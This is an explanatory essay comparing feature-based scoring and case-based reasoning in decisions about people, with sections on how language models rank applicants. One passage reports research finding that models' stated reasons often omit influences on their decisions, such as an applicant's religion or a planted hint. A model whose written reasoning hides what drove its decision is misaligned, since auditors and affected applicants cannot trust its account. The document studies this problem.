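# Case-based and feature-based moral reasoning in language model decisions about people

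## Deciding about a person by features and by cases

Officials, doctors, employers and judges often have to decide whether a person gets a grant, a kidney, a job or a reversal on appeal. Feature-based reasoning extracts named attributes, such as age or income, from an account of the person and combines them by weights or rules. Case-based reasoning considers the particulars of the person's situation together and compares the situation with other cases. The choice between them is much older than computers, and it now arises for language models too, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) describes growing interest in using these models to rank households for scarce housing and patients in emergency departments.

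For example, an office might score applicants for emergency housing grants by adding 2 points for having a child, subtracting 3 for missed appointments and adding 1 for a recent hospital stay. A grant requires a score of at least 1. An applicant who has a child, has missed appointments and was recently in hospital scores 0, so the office refuses the grant. A caseworker who reads the whole file sees that the hospital stay explains the missed appointments. The office presumably subtracts points for missed appointments because they suggest that an applicant is unreliable, which they don't in this case. The caseworker therefore stops counting them, reaches a score of 3 and makes the grant.

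The scoring sheet is an additive model, a formula that multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and sums the results:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a feature's value (here 1 if present and 0 if absent), and each w is that feature's weight. For the applicant, the sum is 2 − 3 + 1 = 0.

Real housing offices have worked this way. The VI-SPDAT is a short questionnaire on housing history, health and social support, and a fixed rubric turns the answers into one score. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than a thousand North American communities have used it, partly because staff need little training to apply it. In Los Angeles, a score between 8 and 17 used to put a person in a queue for permanent supportive housing, ordered by score. According to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025), the city's housing agency gave up the ordering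 and kept the score only as a test of eligibility, because white clients tended to score higher than others and the score did not capture how vulnerable people were. Caseworkers who had discretion sometimes departed from the scores and favoured a less vulnerable household that stood to gain more from intensive help.

### A two-by-two test

The caseworker's decision about one applicant differs from the scoring sheet's result, but the difference might come only from the weight given to each fact, rather than from a different way of reasoning. An experimenter can test this by writing four versions of the applicant's file, keeping the child in all of them and varying the other two facts.

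| Missed appointments | Hospital stay | Additive score | Contextual reader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 2 | 2 |
| Yes | No | −1 | −1 |
| No | Yes | 3 | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 3 |

An interaction is a change in how much one feature counts when another is present. Here it is the effect of missed appointments when there was a hospital stay, minus their effect when there was none. For the additive model that is (0 − 3) − (−1 − 2), which is zero. Other weights would also give zero, because the weight for missed appointments appears in both brackets and cancels. For the contextual reader it is (3 − 3) − (−1 − 2), which is 3.

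The test needs scores because the same verdicts can arise with or without an interaction. The contextual reader's four verdicts are grant, refuse, grant, grant. If the weight of the hospital stay is raised from 1 to 2, the additive scores become 2, −1, 4 and 1, which yield the same verdicts. An experimenter who can get only a yes or no from a model can put each version to it many times and compare approval rates. Rates near the limits still need careful interpretation. A rate cannot rise above 100%, so two facts that each bring it close to 100% will seem to interact even if they do not.

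### Fixed weights, interactions and unlisted details

It is tempting to say that an interaction of 3 proves the caseworker is reading the case. It doesn't, because one more term turns the caseworker's judgement back into a formula:

S = 2 × child − 3 × missed + 1 × hospital + 3 × (missed × hospital)

The last term counts only when both facts are present, and the applicant now scores 3. The formula and the caseworker therefore give the same four scores. The same method works with more features. Ten yes-or-no features form 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations. A table with an entry for each combination would be unwieldy, but it would still be a feature model, and it could match any consistent judge who uses only those ten features.

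Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, separated two assumptions behind the picture of moral factors as weights on a scale. One is that their contributions add up, and the other is that no factor changes the weight or direction of another. One can describe the caseworker as denying either assumption, and the total is the same. The hospital stay may cancel the −3, or the two facts together may contribute something that neither contributes alone.

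Now suppose the file also shows that the hospital stay began a week after the last missed appointment. The formula with the extra term still gives 3, but the caseworker does not, because the stay can't explain the missed appointments. Or suppose a note at the back records that the appointment letters went to an address the applicant had already left. The scoring sheet has no box for either detail. Someone can add one to the next version, but the list of features has to be fixed before the next file arrives.

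A decision-maker can take a person's situation into account to three degrees. It can give listed features fixed weights, allow those features to interact, or stay open to details that nobody listed in advance. Only the third is full case reading, and an experiment that varies two listed facts cannot detect it.

People seem to weigh features in several ways. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed twenty members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Four awarded points to each patient when the choice was hard. Two said that a patient's children should count only if the children or the patient were young, which is an interaction between features. Ten used thresholds or other nonlinear scales, for instance by treating dependants as a yes-or-no matter, so that a second child added nothing. Four who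 had trouble choosing between patients wanted information that was missing from the profiles and thought it might change their minds. Many picked "assign weights and add them up" as the best description of their own method, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. Twenty interviews are too few to establish how common each method is, and people's accounts of their own reasoning are imperfect evidence, but the interviews suggest that a simple weighted sum describes lay moral judgement poorly.

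### Judging by resemblance

Comparison with earlier cases has a formula as well, which psychologists call the exemplar model. *Neural substrates of similarity and rule-based strategies in judgment* describes the simplest version: recall the earlier case most like the new one, give the new one the same value, and take the average if two are equally close. A fuller version lets every remembered case contribute in proportion to its similarity:

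V = (s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + sₘvₘ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ)

Each v is the outcome of an earlier case, and each s is that case's similarity to the new one. *Identifying similarity- and rule-based processes in quantitative judgments* (Seitz, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employer who judges a job applicant by resemblance to people already hired. That employer is following something like this formula, while one who adds up the applicant's skills is following the additive formula.

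The difficulty is in how the formula measures similarity, s. *Exemplar-based judgment or direct recall* explains that in the standard model, which goes back to the psychologists Medin and Schaffer, similarity means overlap of features. Suppose the housing office remembers two applicants. The first had a child and missed appointments but no hospital stay, and the office refused. The second had missed appointments and a hospital stay but no child, and the office made the grant. The new applicant matches each of them on two features out of three. With refusal as 0 and a grant as 1, the formula returns one half, which favours neither outcome. Someone who understands why the new applicant missed the appointments knows which earlier case is the better guide, but a count of shared features leaves out that reason. The exemplar formula therefore takes no more account of unlisted details than the scoring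 sheet does. Casuistry, which argues from clear cases to doubtful ones, lets people judge which resemblances matter, but defenders of statistical prediction see that freedom as a reason to stay with stated features.

It is also hard to tell from people's answers whether they are applying a rule or comparing with remembered examples. Wirebring, Stillesjö and colleagues (2018), in *A Similarity-Based Process for Human Judgment in the Parietal Cortex*, had people judge how poisonous imaginary bugs were from five visible traits. In one experiment, some participants memorised what each trait implied, while others memorised six whole bugs with their toxicity. The researchers had to choose test bugs outside the range of the learned ones, because that is where the two methods give different answers. Brain scans of 74 people showed considerable overlap in activity between the two kinds of judgement,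 and the researchers concluded that comparison with remembered examples runs alongside rule use rather than replacing it. Seitz and colleagues studied 48 students and classed 32 as leaning on a rule and 16 on similarity. The two groups had similar average errors, 1.71 and 1.89 on a scale from 1 to 30. Eye tracking helped to tell them apart, because the similarity group looked more often at the empty corners of the screen where the learned examples had been.

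### How a language model comes to a decision

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the network is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in huge amounts of text. Developers then refine it with example answers and with rewards for good ones. Much of the recent improvement comes from this later stage, called post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the international expert report of that name. Nobody has to enter a table of points for housing grants. The weight a model gives to a missed appointment comes from its training as a whole.

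The prompt that Pokharel and colleagues used in *Street-Level AI* explains two services, emergency shelter and the scarcer transitional housing, and then gives the data on the households. It asks the model to assign one household to each service and to reply only in a fixed template, which leaves no room for reasons. The model usually chooses each token partly at random, so the same data can get different answers on different runs. In that study, the rankings built from these answers were extremely inconsistent from run to run.

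Many prompts ask for reasoning before the answer. The model then writes a chain of thought, a series of steps that ends in a decision. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model can write these steps because it was instructed to think step by step or because its training rewarded them. The steps often improve the answer, but the model generates them as text, just as it generates the answer, and they need not be a record of the computation behind it.

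### Where the detail gets lost

The applicant's hospital stay can be left out of the file before the model sees it, lost while the model processes the file, or omitted from the reasons the model states.

The first kind of loss can happen simply because a form has no box for hospital stays. With long records, it can also happen when software selects which parts to pass on. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) compared five ways of selecting from long histories. In one test, with questions about conversations spread over many sessions, a Qwen model answered 9.0% correctly with the recent context and 45.4% with a hybrid selection. A Mistral model did best with the recent context, at 66.4%, and worst with the full history, at 19.2%, so an office could not fix the problem just by passing on the whole record.

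A model can also fail to use information that is in its prompt. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed school mathematics problems within longer texts and varied the problems' position, the surrounding material and the total length. When the text was 64,000 tokens long and the surrounding material was worked solutions to other problems, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems placed at the end and 8% of those in the middle. Among the five models in the first round, 76% of the wrong answers for the middle position matched the answer to a neighbouring problem. A similar mistake in a housing office would be crediting one applicant with another's hospital stay. Under the same conditions, three of four newer models stayed within 6 percentage points of their end-of-text accuracy, but all four lost between 16 and 56 points when the surrounding material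 was unanswered questions. The study used fifty arithmetic problems per condition, and case files are a different kind of text, but it would still be rash to assume that a model has used a fact just because it was in the prompt.

A model's stated reasons can also leave out a feature that affected its decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to make hiring, loan and university admissions decisions on paired applications that differed in one attribute. In one pair with identical finances, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision from refusing a loan to approving it. In the refusal, the applicant's debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable concern; in the approval, creditworthiness outweighed it. Neither reply cited religion. The average effect was small. Over 2,500 applications, the version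 with a minority religion was approved 3.7 percentage points more often. But when the decision did change, the model cited religion as a reason only 12.4% of the time, so an audit of the written reasons would usually have missed its influence.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the prompt affects the written steps and the steps affect the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, the prompt also affects the answer directly, bypassing the steps. Researchers have tested for this direct effect by planting a hint, such as a suggested answer, and checking whether the written steps disclose its use. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's steps did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews earlier research and cites a figure under 20% for models trained to reason by reinforcement, as well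 as studies in which reasoning models were more faithful than others, though far from perfectly faithful. Tests with planted hints may overstate the problem, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge, and both models they name are now old.

Newer work does not rely on planted hints, but the worry remains. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in ordinary use, then edited the prompt and collected thirty responses to each version. Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming two parameters cut the error to 1 in 30, so the names had been misleading it. With reasoning models, the researchers found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even after reading the chain of thought. Like the two-by-two test, such an edit shows what a decision depends on but not how the network computes it. Karvonen and colleagues also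 tried three tools that read a network's internal activity, but none made it easier to predict which edits would change the behaviour.

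## The view that people should be judged case by case

Defenders of case-based reasoning argue that people are often surer about a particular case than about any rule that covers it, and that a rule gets its meaning and limits from the cases behind it. A defender of scoring sheets could call the caseworker's decision a small correction, since the sheet left out an interaction that next year's version can include. Defenders of case-based reasoning think this reply wrongly treats the sheet as more basic than the case.

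The best-known modern statement of this view is *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), in which the philosophers Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin tried to restore casuistry's reputation. Their confidence in it came partly from working with a US national commission on the protection of research subjects. In *Casuistry as bioethical method*, Braunack-Mayer (2001) quotes their recollection that the eleven commissioners largely agreed about particular judgements but "went their separate ways" when they debated principles. Hospitals have a practical reason to favour this approach because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics* points out, no moral theory has won general agreement and clinicians can't put off a decision until one does.

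### Arguing from a clear case

Jonsen and Toulmin define casuistry as using paradigms and analogies to reach expert opinions about whether a moral obligation exists and how strict it is. Jonsen later wrote out the steps, though their order varies from paper to paper. The casuist classifies the case, sets out its circumstances and identifies the relevant maxim, a rule of thumb such as "persons have a right to take their own risks". The casuist then looks for a paradigm case, in which the maxim plainly applies and almost nobody would dispute the verdict, and argues from it by analogy. Maxims hold with certainty only in typical conditions, so the casuist should indicate how certain the answer is.

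In *Principles and Particularity*, the bioethicist Arras gives an example of these steps. The medical director of a reputable nursing home wants to study why patients with Alzheimer's disease refuse to eat, but the patients can't give informed consent. This is a case of research on human subjects, and the maxim is that researchers need the free and informed consent of the people they study. The paradigm is the Nazi doctors' hypothermia experiments. The maxim alone would forbid the study, so the casuist compares the study's circumstances with those of the Nazi experiments.

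| | Paradigm case | Nursing-home study |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Enslaved ethnic populations | Patients with Alzheimer's disease |
| What | Lethal hypothermia experiments | Studying and filming how patients eat |
| Where | Death camps | A regulated home with a competent review board |
| When | After capture and before execution | After loss of capacity, with the family's consent and an ethics committee's oversight |

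The Nazi doctors killed captives whom nobody could protect. The nursing-home study shares only the missing consent, which is missing because of illness rather than force. Arras concludes only that the differences might be large enough to justify approving the study without the patients' own consent. A casuist would have to be less confident if, for example, the researchers also wanted to delay meals or a family objected. A casuist works out how much consent matters by comparing the cases, whereas someone using a scoring sheet would subtract the same number of points for missing consent in both.

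### Choosing the paradigm

Suppose the casuist had started instead from a nurse who watches a confused patient at meals and writes down what the patient eats. This is plainly good care, and a camera seems a minor addition to it. Arras makes this kind of objection. To place a case in one line of cases rather than another, the casuist needs some standard of what is morally relevant, and so relies on a theory even if no one has stated it. The theory can enter through the way a case is described. Someone who calls withdrawing a feeding tube a killing has already chosen a different paradigm from someone who calls it the end of an ineffective treatment.

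Many casuists accept the point. Arras describes a hard core who treat principles as mere summaries of past verdicts, but moderate casuists use principles to guide the next case and revise them in light of cases. They keep the claim about certainty: if a moral theory turned out to approve of the Nazi experiments, most people would drop the theory. That is a good answer to anyone who wants to settle the theory first, but it helps less with the nursing home, where two people could agree about both clear cases and still disagree about which is closer. *Can phronesis save the life of medical ethics?* similarly argues that casuistry depends on phronesis, or practical wisdom, and that attention to cases is unlikely to bring agreement among people who disagree about which goods are at stake.

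There is also some doubt about whether people reason this way. Braunack-Mayer objects that the national commission was a select group with unusual problems, and that Jonsen and Toulmin reported only their own impressions of it. In 1993 Braunack-Mayer interviewed fifteen general practitioners in South Australia about ethical problems in their work, and thirteen of the interviews were clear enough to analyse. The doctors compared their dilemmas with stories from experience, but often had no clear paradigm to compare them with. The sample was small and consisted entirely of volunteers, but the interviews suggest that everyday reasoning from cases can lack the clear paradigm that the method depends on.

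### When a fact changes sides

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy offers a more general argument against fixed weights. It starts from the holism of reasons, the view that a fact can count for an act in one case and against it, or not at all, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark, whose humour may be a reason to make it or a reason not to, depending on the context. Dancy's own example is that pleasure is usually a reason to do something, but the pleasure a child takes in squashing worms counts against squashing them.

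The same fact can also count against one applicant and in favor of another. Suppose the housing office subtracts 2 points from anyone who has recently turned down a shelter place, on the assumption that they have somewhere else to stay. One applicant turned the place down because a violent former partner was living in the shelter. Here the refusal is evidence of greater need and ought to raise the score. No single weight can be negative for most applicants and positive for this one, and a weight of zero would be wrong for all of them.

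An interaction term would fix this, as it did for the hospital stay:

−2 × refused + 5 × (refused × violent partner)

The refusal now takes 2 points from most applicants and adds 3 for this one. Holism therefore rules out a fixed weight for any fact that counts for some applicants and against others, but it doesn't rule out formulas. Particularists, who deny that moral judgement depends on principles, need a stronger claim. *Particular Reasons* (Berker, 2007) describes it as the claim that no finite statement can capture when a feature gives rise to a reason, or how the reasons in a case combine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* traces the view to the observation that principles commonly have exceptions and that the exceptions often have exceptions. For instance, the former partner might have moved out before the shelter offered the place, and the applicant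 might not have known.

Opponents reply that two cases can't differ morally unless they differ in some other way. So a complete table could, in principle, pair every possible set of facts with the right verdict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides generally agree that such a table would not be a set of moral principles, because it would be hugely long, full of irrelevant facts and useless as an explanation.

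Holism is a claim about what is possible, though. It allows that some facts always count the same way in practice, and a housing office might go for years without meeting an applicant for whom a given weight has the wrong sign. How much an office loses by using fixed weights depends on its applicants and can't be settled by philosophy. Chappell (2005), in a review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles*, adds that particularism has to mean more than that details matter, since anyone who believes in principles can agree that they do.

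### Clinical judgement

People who favour case-by-case judgment often take their examples from medicine. In *How Doctors Think* (2006), Kathryn Montgomery, a scholar of the medical humanities, argues that medicine is a practice rather than a science. She holds that a good doctor's characteristic skill is practical reasoning, which means working out what to do for one patient using general knowledge that doesn't settle the matter.

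Jonsen, the physician Mark Siegler and the lawyer William Winslade turned this kind of reasoning into a routine. A clinician with a hard case collects the facts under four topics: medical indications, the patient's preferences, quality of life, and contextual features such as the allocation of resources. The University of Washington's *Summary of Methodology* calls the result an ethics workup and compares it to the history and physical examination that every medical student learns. The topics have no weights, and the clinician can record any finding under each. An obvious objection is that two clinicians could record the same facts and still disagree about what to do.

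Defenders of case-by-case judgment have a strong point, however, about how hard it is to assign values to features. A feature needs a value before it can have a weight, and sometimes only someone who has understood the case can supply one. Arras recalls a burn patient who refused treatment and articulately asked to die. A form would record the patient's preference as a refusal. The legal scholar Robert Burt suggested that the patient might really have been asking the people nearby whether they still cared. If Burt was right, acting on the recorded preference could have been a tragic mistake. His reading is controversial, but the general point doesn't depend on it.

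### Who tells the story

Arras also shows how much a judgment about a case depends on which details are told. In a short version of another case, a man who injects drugs and has HIV and drug-resistant tuberculosis keeps leaving his hospital room, and the staff fear that he will infect others. The question is whether they should lock him in. The long version adds that the room was very cold and blankets were scarce. Staff had promised him a television and a telephone, and when neither worked, he went looking for them. Nurses took away his clothes. A doctor had a guard handcuff his hands and feet to the bed. He refused painful injections of one drug but accepted it through a drip. He became more cooperative in a warmer room with a television and a telephone, though some weeks later he began pulling out his drips.

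The long version makes it difficult to see him simply as a dangerous nuisance, and Arras thinks it helps readers understand the case better. A sceptic will answer that a skilled storyteller has won readers over, since the tuberculosis is just as infectious in both versions and neither names the people he might have met in the lobby. Jonsen would probably agree that storytelling is powerful, since he puts rhetoric, the art of arguing persuasively for the just and the good, at the centre of casuistry.

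Arras replies that the short version was also a story, roughly the one the doctors and nurses would have told. He recommends gathering accounts from more people, including social workers, before settling what the case is about. This seems right, and it also counts against feature lists, because every entry depends on somebody's account. But gathering more accounts works less well when applicants compete for a scarce grant, because some have an advocate who writes well and others have nobody.

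### Consistency as a check on analogy

People have long suspected that casuists can justify anything. In his *Provincial Letters* (1656–57), Blaise Pascal accused Jesuit casuists of being too lenient with wealthy sinners. Any two cases resemble each other in countless ways, so an ingenious advocate can always find a helpful precedent. Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, agrees that counting shared features doesn't solve this problem, since they may all be morally irrelevant.

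Paulo's answer builds on moral consistency reasoning, a model developed by the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar. In their example, a resistance fighter named Jan Baalsrud collapsed at a family's door in Nazi-occupied Norway. The mother reluctantly concluded that they should surrender him, because the Nazis would murder them all if they found him there. Her son Marius asked what she would want another family to do if he were the one in danger. She could find no morally relevant difference between the two young men, and she changed her mind.

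The model requires more than finding similar cases. Someone who reacts differently to two cases that seem alike looks for a difference that would justify this, then tests that difference on further cases. Paulo illustrates this with Peter Singer's comparison between a child drowning in a nearby pond and a child starving far away. One might say that the pond is different because only one person is there to help. Singer then adds other people who stand around the pond doing nothing, and asks whether the duty to rescue remains. If it does, the proposed difference fails and one of the original reactions has to change.

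Consistency doesn't determine which one. The mother might have decided that a family in Marius's case would have to give him up too. Paulo also acknowledges that the method mostly rules judgements out and that it needs a pair of cases, whereas most moral problems turn up one at a time. He therefore combines it with a form of casuistry modelled on the common law. The casuist states the result of each case as a tentative rule. A later casuist who thinks a new case is different may narrow the rule by adding a condition, but the narrower rule must still justify the original decision.

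The housing office could add an exception for illness to its rule of refusing people who miss appointments. This is allowed if the applicant it refused earlier had not been ill. The exception is then available to everyone who applies afterwards, which discourages the office from inventing an excuse for a favourite. Paulo accepts that as decisions accumulate, more cases will fall directly under existing rules and can be decided without an analogy, though a purist might dislike this.

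### The right to be an exception

Casuistry advises the person making a decision, while Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, ask what the person being judged may demand. A rule learned from data, such as a credit score, can work well on average and still fail some people through no fault of their own. They argue that a decision-maker must not presume that the rule fits the individual. Before harming someone, the decision-maker must take care to exclude the possibility that the person is an exception, with more care required when the possible harm is greater. They compare this with *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences and required courts to consider the character and record of the individual offender.

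The right has three components: individualization, uncertainty and harm. Individualization is the amount of relevant information about the person that the rule takes into account. It helps, but it can't remove all uncertainty. Some uncertainty comes from missing information, and some from events that nobody can yet know about. Extra detail can even increase uncertainty. If a rule predicts a patient's future from similar patients in the past, every added detail leaves fewer patients who are similar. Harm determines how much uncertainty is acceptable. Cen and Raghavan imagine an official deciding whether to confine a newborn for life because of a prediction that the child will commit murder. Even if the official knew every fact available at birth, the prediction would be far too uncertain to justify the confinement.

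Violating this right is different from making a mistake. A judge who denies bail never finds out whether the defendant would have returned for trial, so the defendant can't prove the judge was wrong. The defendant can still ask whether the judge had sufficient grounds. A careful decision may turn out badly without violating the right, and nobody can cancel a decision just by claiming to be an exception. The right shifts the burden of proof to the decision-maker. When Eric Loomis challenged a Wisconsin prison sentence that had drawn on a secret risk-scoring method, the state's supreme court answered in part that Loomis could have denied or explained the information behind the score. Cen and Raghavan would instead require the decision-maker to show that the score suited Loomis's case.

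This gives case-by-case judgement less support than it might seem to. A feature-based rule could respect the right if it included a measure of uncertainty in its output and a human then looked closely at the uncertain cases. Cen and Raghavan say they don't want to abolish data-driven rules. One of their reasons for doubting such rules is that most have fixed inputs and can't use a kind of fact that was absent from their training data. That reason applies less well to a language model, which accepts free text, so an applicant can at least give it an unforeseen explanation.

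### Whether a correct verdict is enough

Kidder, D'Cruz and Varshney (2024), in *Empathy and the Right to Be an Exception*, argue that whether someone has had a hearing depends on how the decision-maker considers their explanation, and not only on whether the verdict is correct. They imagine a lender that approves or refuses loans at random. An applicant with exceptional circumstances might get the right answer, but only by luck. Because those circumstances played no causal role in the decision, the lender has not honoured the applicant's right to be an exception.

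Kidder and colleagues recognise that language models don't decide at random. They object that a model predicts words from data about other people, while a human judge can also empathise. They define empathy as sharing some of a person's feeling, imagining the situation from that person's point of view, and remaining aware that one is a different person. They say a human can combine empathy with statistics and general theories of behaviour, whereas a model has only the correlations and is limited to the person "on paper".

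The random lender example shows only that an excusing fact has to affect the decision, and a language model could meet that condition. Editing the file, as in the two-by-two test, would show whether a given model does. To rule out all models, Kidder and colleagues must also assume that a fact counts properly only when it affects the decision through empathy. They argue that empathy can pick up what a written description leaves out. But many appeal judges, and caseworkers who work from files, also know people only through written descriptions. A model's training on other people's words also doesn't show that it can only match a new person to people described in its training data. Whether it can do more depends on what the network computes, and the random lender example is not evidence about that.

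Kidder and colleagues expect models to become at least as accurate as people in judging character, and they concede that a sufficiently capable model could, in a sense, honour the right. They asked GPT-4, now an old model, about a job candidate rejected for a gap in employment who had been caring for a terminally ill parent. It leaned towards reconsidering the candidate. This is weak evidence in the model's favour, since almost any sympathetic explanation might have produced the same answer. A better test would include a candidate whose dates of care didn't match the gap, to check whether the model can tell exceptions from excuses as well as respond to the details of a case.

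Kidder and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on what models can detect. Trying to see things from someone's point of view takes effort, and they regard that effort as a form of respect that accuracy can't replace. They leave open whether the effort is valuable in itself or only useful. They also admit that empathy favours people who resemble the judge and neglects larger groups. An applicant for a grant might still reasonably prefer a caseworker who tried to understand them over a more accurate machine, though the other applicants for the same grant might not.

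## The view that decisions should rest on stated features

Defenders of stated features think a decision-maker should settle which facts matter, write them down and combine them the same way for everyone. They can admit that a caseworker notices things a form leaves out, but they doubt that the caseworker uses them well. Psychologists have been collecting evidence on this for almost a century.

### Formulas against experts

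In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 offenders by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. Burgess took 21 facts about each offender, such as age and number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also predicted who would succeed on parole. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for every offender.

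In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about twenty studies comparing clinical prediction, in which a person combines the facts in their head, with statistical prediction, in which the facts are combined by a formula or table. Statistical prediction did at least as well in every study, once a statistical error is corrected in one that Meehl had first counted in the clinicians' favor.

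The fullest later review is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues of studies on human health and behaviour. On average, formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts, and they were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In an earlier summary of the same project, Grove and Meehl count 136 studies. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 64 of them, experts were clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly equal in the other 64. A clear difference meant, for example, being right 60% of the time against 50%.

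Because there were so many ties, the record shows only that experts rarely beat a formula, not that they usually lose. But most of the studies gave the experts everything the formula had and more, and none gave the formula extra information. Experience and professional training made little difference. The eight wins for the experts had nothing obvious in common, so they don't point to a field where people should trust their own judgement. Grove and Meehl count a tie in the formula's favour because formulas are cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least twelve times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

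Interactions between features also mattered less than one might expect. Excluding one unusually large study, formulas that allowed interactions did only about two percentage points better than formulas that didn't. The housing applicant's hospital stay shows that an interaction can decide a case, but across many cases, simply adding up the features may work almost as well.

### Why crude weights do well

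The formulas don't even need good weights. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), calls a linear model "proper" if its weights are those that best fit known outcomes, and "improper" if they come from somewhere else, such as intuition or chance. The simplest improper model puts every feature on a common scale, scores each so that higher values predict a higher outcome, and weights them all equally.

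The table shows how strongly several kinds of prediction correlated with the outcome in four of the comparisons that Dawes reports. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relation.

| Outcome | Human judges | Formula imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
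| Student grades (judges in Illinois) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Student grades (judges in Oregon) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

To build the imitating formula, researchers work out the weights that best reproduce an expert's past judgements, then use those weights in the expert's place. The formula contains no information about the outcome beyond what is in the expert's judgements, yet it predicts the outcome better than the expert does. The usual explanation is that people apply their own weights inconsistently. A caseworker scoring files in the morning might take off 3 points for missed appointments, but take off only 1 in the afternoon after reading several sadder files. The formula takes off the same amount every time. Language models can be inconsistent too. The models that ranked households for shelter gave very different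 rankings from run to run.

Inconsistency can't be the full explanation, because random weights did about as well as the judges' own. The judges therefore seem to have contributed little beyond knowing whether each feature counts for or against a person. Dawes explains that the exact weights often matter little. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated features that each have a variance of 1, one office might score applicants by X + 2Y and another by 2X + Y. The two scores have a covariance of 4 and each has a variance of 5, so their correlation is 4/5, or .80. The offices would rank most applicants in a similar order. Fitted weights can even do worse than equal ones when there are few past cases to learn from. Dawes puts the number needed at 15 or 20 for each feature.

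This method still needs people to choose the features and record them. Dawes cites a study in which expert doctors described features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features those doctors had recorded did predict survival.

A feature can also be a matter of judgement. In a 1941 study that Grove and Meehl describe, a scale for predicting the results of electroshock therapy combined 30 ratings, many of them psychiatrists' impressions. It correctly identified 90% of the patients who went into remission, while the psychiatric staff identified 52%. This partly answers the worry that only someone who understands a patient can say what a refusal of treatment means. That person could rate the refusal, and the formula could combine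 the rating with the other features.

### The broken leg

Meehl also supplied the standard objection to following formulas. Suppose a formula gives a probability of 0.84 that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday. The researcher then learns that the professor broke a thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to stick with the formula. The rarity of broken legs doesn't answer the objection, because there are many different rare facts, and together they may affect many people.

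Meehl replies mostly with arithmetic. Suppose an expert and a formula make yes-or-no predictions about 100 people and disagree about 20 of them. They are equally accurate about the other 80. Exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, so if the expert usually had good grounds for departing from the formula, the expert would be right in more than 10 of the 20 cases and more accurate overall. Experts are hardly ever more accurate overall, so their departures must tend to be mistakes. They remember the times they corrected the formula's errors and forget the times they overrode a correct prediction.

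The evidence doesn't show that experts see too many broken legs, though people often summarise this reply that way. Grove and Meehl acknowledge that an expert may disagree with the formula just by weighing the ordinary facts inconsistently, without having noticed anything special. Suppose an expert disagrees with the formula in 20 cases. Five are deliberate exceptions, and the expert is right in 4 of them. The other 15 come from inconsistency, and the expert is right in 4 of those. The formula is right more often overall, by 12 to 8, but banning the exceptions would make the expert less accurate. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement. If deliberate exceptions turn out to help, Grove and Meehl would advise experts to follow the formula in general and set a high threshold for overruling it.

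The broken leg meets that threshold because anyone can verify the cast, and everyone knows that it would probably keep someone at home for the evening. A housing applicant who was in a hospital bed on the day of an appointment has an equally good excuse. An applicant who says that low spirits made it hard to leave the house may be telling the truth, but the office can't easily check this, and it probably doesn't know how many people in that state keep their appointments anyway.

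### When there is no outcome to check

All of these studies had a measured outcome, such as whether parolees succeeded or what grades students got. Moral decisions often have no such outcome. If a hospital gives a kidney to a young patient rather than to an older one with two children, nothing that happens later will show which of them should have received it. The success of formulas at prediction therefore can't establish that a formula should decide what people deserve.

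It still bears on the predictions within a moral decision. An office that wants its grants to prevent evictions has to judge who would lose their home without a grant. Grove and Meehl argue more generally that anyone who chooses an intervention relies on a belief about what it will do.

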